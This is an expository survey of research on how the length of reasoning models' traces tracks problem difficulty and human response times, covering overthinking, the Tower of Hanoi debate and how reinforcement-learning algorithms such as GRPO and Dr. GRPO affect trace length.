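The average number of tokens per problem grew roughly exponentially with the difficulty *b*, so each additional unit of *b* multiplied the average by about the same factor. Patel and colleagues say that essentially every model wrote more on harder problems, but their plot shows only averages over all the configurations, and a few configurations with very long outputs could dominate those averages.

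The token counts also include the question. Of the 820 problems, 229 come with images or PDF documents, and problems that involve understanding a document were among the harder ones. Some of the growth in token counts may therefore come from longer inputs.

Much of the curve also reflects failed attempts. The strongest model had an ability of about 1.6, while most difficulties lay between −3.3 and 10.3. Even this model would be expected to score less than half on any problem with a difficulty above 1.6. A model that can't find an answer may keep trying until it gives up, and in that case the length of its trace is a poor measure of how many tokens a solution takes.

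Some of the problems are hard but don't need many steps. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes began in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. Noticing this takes very little serial reasoning, and a long trace would mostly record the search for a clue.

### Problems that students find hard

The difficulties in *GIM* come from the models' own scores. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead compared the length of GPT-OSS-20B's output with human difficulty, using the competition problems from the first section. The model wrote more on problems that students found harder at all three effort levels, most clearly at high effort. This was true even of problems that it solved reliably, so failed searches can't explain the whole pattern.

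They conclude that length reflects what humans find difficult rather than the model's own chance of failing. The second claim is less certain, because output also got longer as the pass rate fell. They sampled only five attempts per problem, so the measured pass rate could take only six values. The difficulty scores come from large numbers of students and are much less noisy, so they would correlate more closely with length even if human difficulty and the model's chance of failing mattered equally.

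A model may write a lot about a problem it can easily solve, because it recognises the type of problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations, and applied them before the model had written anything. For GPT-OSS-20B, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.84 with how difficult humans find the problems. For the model's pass rate, the correlation was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.40 at high.

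A formula based only on which words appeared in the question already reached 0.74 for human difficulty. The wording of a competition problem evidently indicates a lot about how hard it is, so a model could set the length of its trace from such cues without estimating how many steps the solution needs. The probes don't show that models do this, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes.

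### Seconds and tokens

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types, and compared the time people took with the number of tokens the models wrote. They counted tokens because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

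*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares human response times with the lengths of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so human times account for about a third of the variation in length within a type. The correlation across the averages for the seven types was much higher, at 0.97, but it comes from only seven points. These range from simple sums to grid puzzles, and almost any reasonable measure of effort would put those two at opposite ends.

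Arthur extended the comparison to guessing the best explanation, in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader has to decide whether this was because Alec jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone rang during a performance. Unlike many deductive problems, these items have no form that a model could learn to recognise as a sign of how hard they are.

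After controlling for item length, the correlation between the response times of 120 people and the models' token counts ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that training for reasoning produces the correlation.

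These figures probably understate the relation, because each uses one trace per item. When Arthur averaged 25 traces per item from GPT-OSS-20B, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Human times are noisy too, so no predictor could account for all the variation in them. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts accounted for 30% of the total variation, or 35% of the variation that could be predicted.

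All of these studies identified hard items by observing people or models solve them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) instead set the difficulty in advance. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice is usually easier when only one post contains a racist slur than when both contain the same slur, because it then depends on other things, such as the topic or the replies.

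People took 31% longer when the slurs in a pair were the same. Six reasoning models also wrote longer traces for these pairs, from 51% longer for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% longer for Qwen 3.5 9B. Summaries of Gemini's traces mentioned replies and likes more often for these pairs, so at least some of the extra text was about those details.

This is better evidence that difficulty itself makes traces longer, because the posts were new and of similar length, and the task had no correct answer that could have been used as an outcome reward. Davidson grants that models may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons. Such a habit would still make them write more on the harder cases here.

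For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19. For averages over each combination of slurs, it was 0.85 to 0.93. Averaging can produce a gap this large by removing noise. Suppose that difficulty explains 5% of the variation in people's times and 50% of the variation in a model's token counts, and the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation for single decisions is then √(0.05 × 0.5), about 0.16. Davidson's roughly 27,000 pairs fall into 28 combinations, with nearly a thousand in each. Averaging that many decisions removes almost all of the noise, so the correlation between the averages would be about 0.99. The high figure means that the *kinds* of case that take people longer also tend to get longer traces, but a long trace may still reveal little about how long one person will take over one case. The same caution applies to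 the 0.97 across seven types of problem.

On some tasks, the number of tokens a model writes does not track how long people take. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared token use with human response times on pseudowords, invented strings that look like words. It found no general relation across reasoning models, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer. With only 50 items, a correlation must be about 0.28 to differ significantly from zero. Several correlations on other tasks were weaker than that, so the result rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

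### Adaptation or habit

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the comparison with humans, also published three letters criticizing it. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work differently, as when a bird and a car both travel. De Varda and colleagues accept this and say they compared how people and models distribute effort, not the processes behind it.

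Vankov and colleagues objected that models may have learned templates for how much to write. When the researchers changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks, and it wrote at length even about 2 + 2. Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may help a model reach its answer without faithfully recording how it does so, in which case the trace's length could be a poor measure of the model's work.

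In a follow-up, Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlation between trace length and human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across the six tasks and hardly differed between effort levels. They take this as a sign that the match is real, because a coincidental match should not persist when the effort level changes.

But the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low effort. With such similar token counts, the correlation with human times would be nearly the same at both settings, whatever the reason for that correlation. Hu and Wang suggest that the effort setting acts as a ceiling, which traces on easy problems never reach. This fits their tasks but may not hold for harder ones, such as the olympiad problems on which o3-mini wrote much more at high effort.

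Their arithmetic comparisons are more informative. They checked whether the models wrote more for subtraction than addition, three numbers than two, two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, and sums with carrying than sums without. The harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. These results aren't independent, because each comparison appears at three effort levels that produced almost the same traces. Some of the harder questions are also longer.

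The clearest example is carrying in addition, since 27 + 45 and 23 + 45 look equally long but only the first requires a carry. People took significantly longer on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths showed the same pattern. A fixed template for addition problems would produce traces of the same length for both sums, so this model must respond to finer differences than the type of problem. For the two models together, the effect of carrying with digits fell just short of significance.

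Training also seems to affect how closely trace length follows difficulty. Hu and Wang cite work in which researchers trained smaller models to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The imitators' traces still looked like long reasoning, but the average correlation between trace length and human times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34. Imitation may therefore teach a model what long reasoning looks like more than when to use it.

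### Persisting and giving up

Two solvers can both take longer on hard problems but spend the extra time differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues to separate how long solvers take from how they spend the extra time. On 400 grid puzzles, five reasoning models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared attempts at the same puzzle.

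People who solved a given puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed, whereas the models' traces were longer on failed attempts. This seems to be partly because some people give up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Reasoning models rarely give up early and tend to keep writing when they can't find the pattern.

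The contrast was similar for questions about everyday cause and effect, but less clear for problems about relations between objects. On those problems, longer attempts were more often right for both people and models when Wang analysed the groups separately, but each model made only five to eight errors. The data contain one attempt per model and problem, so these comparisons are between different models on the same puzzle. Studies that sampled one model repeatedly also found that failed traces tend to be longer, though this doesn't show whether the length causes the failure.

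Wang's results make token count a less reliable measure of effort, because a longer trace uses more computation but doesn't necessarily make more progress. Failed traces on the grid puzzles contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length, while failed traces on the relational problems contained more repetition. In a token count, hedging and repetition have the same weight as steps that bring the solution closer.

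### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

When a large model solves a problem, nobody knows exactly how many steps the problem requires or what traces the model saw in training. To avoid both uncertainties, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues, in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a trace of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising square it has found so far. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needs to solve it.

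On mazes like those in training, the network wrote longer traces when A* needed more operations. On other kinds of maze, trace length was only weakly related to the number of operations. Empty grids need almost no search because they have no walls, yet the network often wrote very long traces for them and solved only 5 out of 100. A companion paper from the same group reports a correlation of 0.02 between trace length and difficulty.

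These results show that trace length can correlate with difficulty even if the model has no general ability to adjust it. The network had learned what search traces look like for one type of maze, and longer searches have longer traces. Someone who tested it only on familiar mazes would have seen a strong correlation and could easily have mistaken it for adaptation.

The maze results are much weaker evidence about whether large reasoning models behave the same way. The maze network learned by imitation from a single kind of problem, whereas large models train on varied text, and outcome rewards then reinforce whatever length leads to correct answers. Davidson's invented posts were also unfamiliar, and the models wrote more on the harder pairs. But the weaker match in models trained to imitate reasoning traces and the null result on pseudowords, a kind of task that few developers would train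 on, both look like milder forms of what happened with the mazes. The safest reading is that the relation between length and difficulty carries over to some new tasks, and that a correlation on problems similar to the training data can't show which ones.

### A part and the whole

Any test of whether length follows difficulty depends on the measure of difficulty, unless one problem contains another. Suppose a question asks for both the sum of the numbers from 1 to 7 and the square of 46. A procedure that answers both parts also answers the second, so the minimum length for the second part can't exceed the minimum for the whole question. If the parts are independent, the trace for the whole question should be about as long as the two separate traces combined.

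In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most models wrote more when a single type of question became more complex. The length of their reasoning evidently reflected, roughly, which version of a task was harder. But the lengths for the parts of a problem didn't add up to the length for the whole as they should, and some models wrote more for one part than for the whole.

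Training can reduce the mismatch. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that the researchers retrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on examples whose lengths did add up. Its deviation from the expected lengths fell by 40.5%, and its reasoning improved on all six benchmarks. The headline is broader than the study, which started from only 40 tasks and included no proprietary models. But a single clear case of a model writing a longer trace for part of a problem than for the whole problem shows that the length a model produces is not always a good guide to the minimum length.

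### Puzzles of growing size

The best-known evidence against a steady rise in length is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

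As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer traces. Near the point where their accuracy fell to zero, the traces began to shorten, although the models had most of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference. The researchers saw the shortening as a limit on how far reasoning effort scales with a problem's complexity.

One criticism in Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which appeared within days, concerned output limits. If a move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves alone for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi requires some 330,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000. Some models stopped partway through the list and said that the pattern continues. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in a few thousand tokens. That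 is a different task, though, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and writing it doesn't require carrying out the moves.

Lawsen's other criticism was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the scoring counted every such attempt as a failure. Those results don't measure the models' ability, and it isn't clear how long a trace for an impossible puzzle should be.

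Output limits explain the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles, as critics argued, but not all of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stopped solving the puzzle by about 10 disks, which takes 1,023 moves and would have fitted within the limit. Occasional errors may be enough to explain this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of completing 7 disks, a 36% chance of completing 10 and a less than 2% chance of completing 12. Accuracy can therefore collapse when a few disks are added, without any change in how the model works.

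Slips don't explain why the traces got shorter. The models may have stopped listing the moves because the full list would have been long. If so, the decline reflects a learned tendency to avoid very long answers more than a limit on reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* can't separate these explanations, because in this puzzle the length of the answer and the amount of work grow together.

The number of moves a puzzle requires is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about five in the river-crossing puzzle, whose solutions are much shorter. The Hanoi moves follow a simple rule, while each crossing has to satisfy several constraints at once.

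Later tests have revised the findings for both puzzles. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) included only solvable river crossings in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reasoning models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when they could work in stages. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) completed 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the strategy, used a separate call for each move, and took a vote among several answers each time. The result shows that a model can carry out a very long solution if errors don't accumulate, but because no single trace had to be long, it doesn't show how trace length would grow if a model had to solve the whole puzzle in one response. The reasoning models in the Apple study have also had several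 generations of successors, so the puzzle sizes at which they collapsed no longer describe current models.

### Long answers to easy questions

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for long replies to easy questions, such as DeepSeek-R1's reply to "What is 1 plus 2?" Chen, Xu and colleagues measured it early on in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024). To add 2 and 3, models in the style of OpenAI's o1 used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary models (1,953% more). QwQ-32B-Preview worked out the answer 13 times in a single response.

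A model can overthink even if the length of its traces correlates with difficulty. Suppose one model writes 20 tokens on an easy problem, 200 on a medium one and 2,000 on a hard one, while another writes ten times as much on each. Their trace lengths have the same correlation with difficulty, because multiplying every length by ten doesn't change a correlation. So the long traces for 2 + 2 that Vankov and colleagues pointed out don't refute the match between trace lengths and human times, and that match can't show that a model writes a sensible amount.

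Newer models still differ widely in how much they write for the same work. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 25 models on a set of logic tasks and found that their "verbalization overhead", roughly their wordiness after allowing for the work involved, varied about ninefold. This overhead was only weakly related to model size. The models' rankings by accuracy and by token efficiency also differed (rank correlation of 0.63).

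In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run. A high share doesn't prove overthinking, because many benchmarks ask for a very short answer, and even a modest trace is much longer than that. Changes in the share are easier to interpret. For GPT-5.5 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the highest setting. If other costs stayed the same, spending on reasoning rose by about 80%. Across the study, such increases in effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

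## How reinforcement learning makes traces longer

DeepSeek-R1 writes thousands of tokens on a competition problem. Its developers rewarded correct answers and never rewarded length, but its traces grew over thousands of training steps. Some of this growth probably made the model more accurate, and some may have come from the training formula, which penalises long wrong answers too lightly. In other runs with the same kind of reward, traces became shorter.

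### The training loop

In each step of training on mathematics, the model samples several attempts at each problem, a program compares their final answers with the known one, and an update to the weights makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) describes such a run, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 trained this way without first imitating worked solutions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 attempts at each. Attempts received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format, but none for the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek's mathematics training problems included no proofs, because proofs are hard to check automatically.

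DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. In the version that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, analyse, training maximises the following quantity for a group of *G* attempts:

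*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*L*ᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) *A*ᵢ )

Here *L*ᵢ is the number of tokens in attempt *i*, and ρᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token *t* divided by the token's probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range around 1, so changing a token's probability too far brings no further gain.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The advantages change with the number of correct attempts:

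| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

### Longer traces and higher scores

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The biggest gains were on hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH dataset rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

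At step 8,200 of training, DeepSeek doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both trace length and accuracy jumped. Part of the jump may come from traces that the old limit would have cut off. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as an "aha moment", in which the model developed a new way of reasoning by itself. But the timing roughly matches the change of limit, so the higher limit may partly explain why the word became more common.

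OpenAI had reported similar progress a few months before DeepSeek, in less detail. Its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), shows accuracy on AIME rising smoothly both with more training and with more computation per answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 got 74% right, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and switch approach when one failed. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or give trace lengths in the announcement, so it is not direct evidence that o1's traces grew during training.

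The simplest explanation for the growth is that longer traces solve more problems, so training reinforces them. A comparison by Guo and colleagues gives this some support. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 got 61.8% right using an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o got 24.7% right using an average of 711. Taking a vote among 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens in total than one DeepSeek-R1 trace but barely improved GPT-4o's score, since separate attempts can't build on each other. But the two models differ in many ways besides trace length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

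Length without useful content doesn't seem to help. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding a small vision-language model directly for longer answers. The answers became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Habits from the base model

Another explanation is that the model already checks and corrects itself sometimes before reinforcement learning, and the training makes it do so more often. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek later trained into R1-Zero. Its answers already contained phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking".

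The base model may have picked up some of these habits from other reasoning models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its training data included web pages with many answers by OpenAI models. To rule out this influence, they also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it answered 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems correctly, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gains therefore don't depend on copying o1, although any base model could learn self-correction from people's ordinary writing.

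The habits of the base model also seem to affect how much it gains from training. Hu and colleagues describe work on four of them: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Base models that already did these things gained much more from the same reinforcement learning than models that did not.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds any new ability. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, base models matched their trained versions when both could make many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. In another study, training led to solutions that the base model had never produced. Either way, a reward for correct answers can lengthen traces only if the model sometimes writes a longer one that reaches the correct answer.

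### The length bias

A third explanation is the factor 1/*L*ᵢ in the GRPO formula, which averages over the tokens of each attempt. In the group with two correct attempts, every wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Each token therefore contributes −0.00058 if the wrong attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but −0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. As a result, the model gets a much weaker correction per token for long wrong attempts than for short ones.

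Among correct attempts, the same division favours short ones, so an attempt of 1,000 tokens gets ten times as much reinforcement per token as one of 10,000. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias shortens traces overall when the model's accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. The paper predicts only a modest effect in GRPO, where correct and wrong attempts roughly balance, and a larger one in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

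This implies that hard training problems can lengthen traces even if the extra tokens are useless. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on hard training sets, the bias pushes length up until the model solves most of the questions. Experiments in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) are consistent with this. They used a simpler training method with a similar bias, and models that learned from both correct and wrong answers wrote more than models that learned only from correct ones.

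Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant instead of each attempt's length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation. Every token of a wrong attempt then gets the same penalty however long the attempt is, so a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens gets ten times the total penalty of one with 1,000. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, also gives every token equal weight, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains.

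Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was trained on MATH problems with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. At first, traces grew along with the reward under both. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with about the same accuracy. The bias in GRPO therefore seems to explain much of the later growth but not the early growth, which also occurred without it.

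It is uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in the *Nature* paper doesn't divide by length, so if DeepSeek's code follows it, the traces must have grown for another reason. But formulas and code don't always match. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula also doesn't divide by length, and found that the code in all five does.

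PPO can also limit the length of traces. Guo and colleagues explain that it usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token if the model has moved away from an earlier version of itself. These penalties add up, so a long trace can lose more reward than a short one. GRPO applies its version of the penalty outside the reward.

The measured increase in the length of wrong answers can be small. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 grade-school problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. With so few problems and so little training, the 14-token difference could be due to chance.

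### Runs in which traces got shorter

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, and its answers became shorter as its accuracy rose. They found the same trend in one of their small networks on sums with 24 additions. The network began with an equal mix of solution lengths and increasingly used five steps, its most accurate length. Five was also the shortest length they report, so the result doesn't show whether training favours the most accurate length or just a short one.

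The effect of reinforcement learning on trace length seems to depend heavily on how long the model's traces are before training. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that training lengthened the answers of a Gemma model and shortened those of a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The Gemma model's answers were extremely short at first, and its longer attempts succeeded more often, so the reward reinforced them. For models that already write long traces, the reward may favour shorter ones, since their longer attempts at a given question are more often wrong (see "The trace length at which accuracy is highest").

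Hu and colleagues describe studies in which, within a training run, outputs first became shorter while the model mastered basic skills, then longer as it learned to combine those skills into plans.

Reinforcement learning may not lengthen traces much on easy tasks. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to choose the most relevant document for a search query, and their answers didn't grow noticeably. The task needs less reasoning than mathematics, and the models had already learned to follow instructions. Training with some algorithms can even remove most of the reasoning. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), versions of a small model trained with GRPO averaged 545 to 668 tokens on signal-processing mathematics. Versions trained with GSPO or a related algorithm averaged 244 to 396, with similar or better accuracy. The reward checked only the final answer, so it didn't penalize missing steps.

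A single run can lengthen some traces and shorten others. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before and after ordinary GRPO training:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 39.6% | 16,531 | 13,054 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.6% | 31.4% | 15,799 | 12,985 |
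| AMC 2023 | 70.8% | 81.9% | 9,351 | 9,917 |
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 85.6% | 5,399 | 7,138 |

Training made the model more accurate on all four problem sets. Its traces got shorter on the two hardest sets and longer on the two easier ones, so trace length differed less between hard and easy problems. Before training, the model wrote about three times as much for an AIME 2024 problem as for a MATH-500 problem. Afterwards, it wrote less than twice as much.

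Chance also affects trace length. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a MiniCPM model several times with GRPO, using different random seeds for the data. The average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens across runs, so a single run is weak evidence of the length that an algorithm tends to produce. *Agon* (2026) describes a run in which GRPO lengthened the average trace from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens and raised accuracy by 7 points.

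### Problems that give no signal

If all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group. If *p* is the pass rate, a group of *G* independent attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Pass rate | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Mixed groups with 16 attempts |
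|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

If all 32 problems in one of R1-Zero's training steps had a pass rate of 1%, only about five of the groups would provide any signal. With 64 attempts per problem, 47% of the groups would contain a success, but generating them would take four times as much compute.

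Many developers therefore filter problems by pass rate. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced DAPO, discard groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and sample more problems until the batch is full. In their tests, adding this filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. Filtering during training has an advantage over choosing the problems once at the start, because pass rates change as the model improves.

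A filter also prevents a problem that can arise when the reward has several parts. *EFRame* (2025) points out that if every answer in a group is wrong and the reward also favours brevity, length alone determines the advantages. The model then learns to prefer the shortest wrong answer. "Training models to fit trace length to difficulty" covers such rewards.

Among the mixed groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives those with mostly successes or mostly failures more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less in total than evenly split ones. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the sizes of the advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 in an even split. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, the division gives very easy and very hard problems larger advantages than evenly split ones. That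 is true only of the attempts with the rarer outcome, such as the single success among eight, which has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 in an even split.

Training problems can be easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on several sets of problems. With one prompt format, training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on harder tests. The model could already solve many difficult problems, and the prompt format had lowered its initial score, so the easy problems may mainly have restored an existing ability.

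### Raising the token limit in stages

A problem can also give no signal because its solution doesn't fit within the token limit. Suppose a model would solve a problem in 60% of its attempts without a limit, but only one in ten of its correct traces fits. Its measured pass rate is then 6%. If none fits, the pass rate is zero, and a filter will discard the problem as too hard even though the model can solve it. If a few correct traces fit, the update reinforces those, so a tight limit also pushes the model towards shorter solutions.

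A high token limit from the start avoids this but wastes computation on long traces that fail, so some developers raise the limit in stages. R1-Zero's training had two stages. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) used three for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They raised the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1% over the whole run. Starting with a low limit forces the model to solve what it can in a short trace before it gets room for problems that need more.

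Token limits also differ between training and testing. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), models could write up to 28,000 tokens during training and, in most cases, 81,920 when tested on AIME. No trace longer than 28,000 tokens could finish and earn a reward in training, so the models' behavior beyond that point had to carry over from shorter traces.

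### Selecting and copying long traces

Researchers also train other models to imitate long traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a set of 59,000. They removed the questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, then sampled from a range of subjects and favoured questions with longer traces, on the assumption that these were harder. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the traces for the selected questions, and it scored 50.0% on AIME 2024.

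Length alone was a poor guide for choosing questions. Choosing the 1,000 with the longest traces gave a score of 33.3%, slightly below the 36.7% for a random 1,000. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the difference between 50.0% and 33.3% is five questions. Still, the result fits the evidence that a long trace can reflect a failed search or wordiness as well as a hard problem.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. The 395,000 mathematical examples averaged 6,094 tokens. The table shows the AIME 2024 scores that Guo and colleagues reported.

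| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, imitation worked much better than reinforcement learning, even when the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps. One likely reason is that a weak model seldom solves hard problems by itself and so gets little signal from an outcome reward, while a worked trace gives it something to learn at every token. In DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with small models, the models' answers grew longer but became repetitive, and the models made no meaningful progress on AIME.

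A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one also learns the larger model's trace lengths, whether or not they suit it. Wu and colleagues argue that models of different ability need examples with steps of different sizes.

### The cost of the longest traces

Training R1-Zero took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. That figure doesn't include the cost of training the base model.

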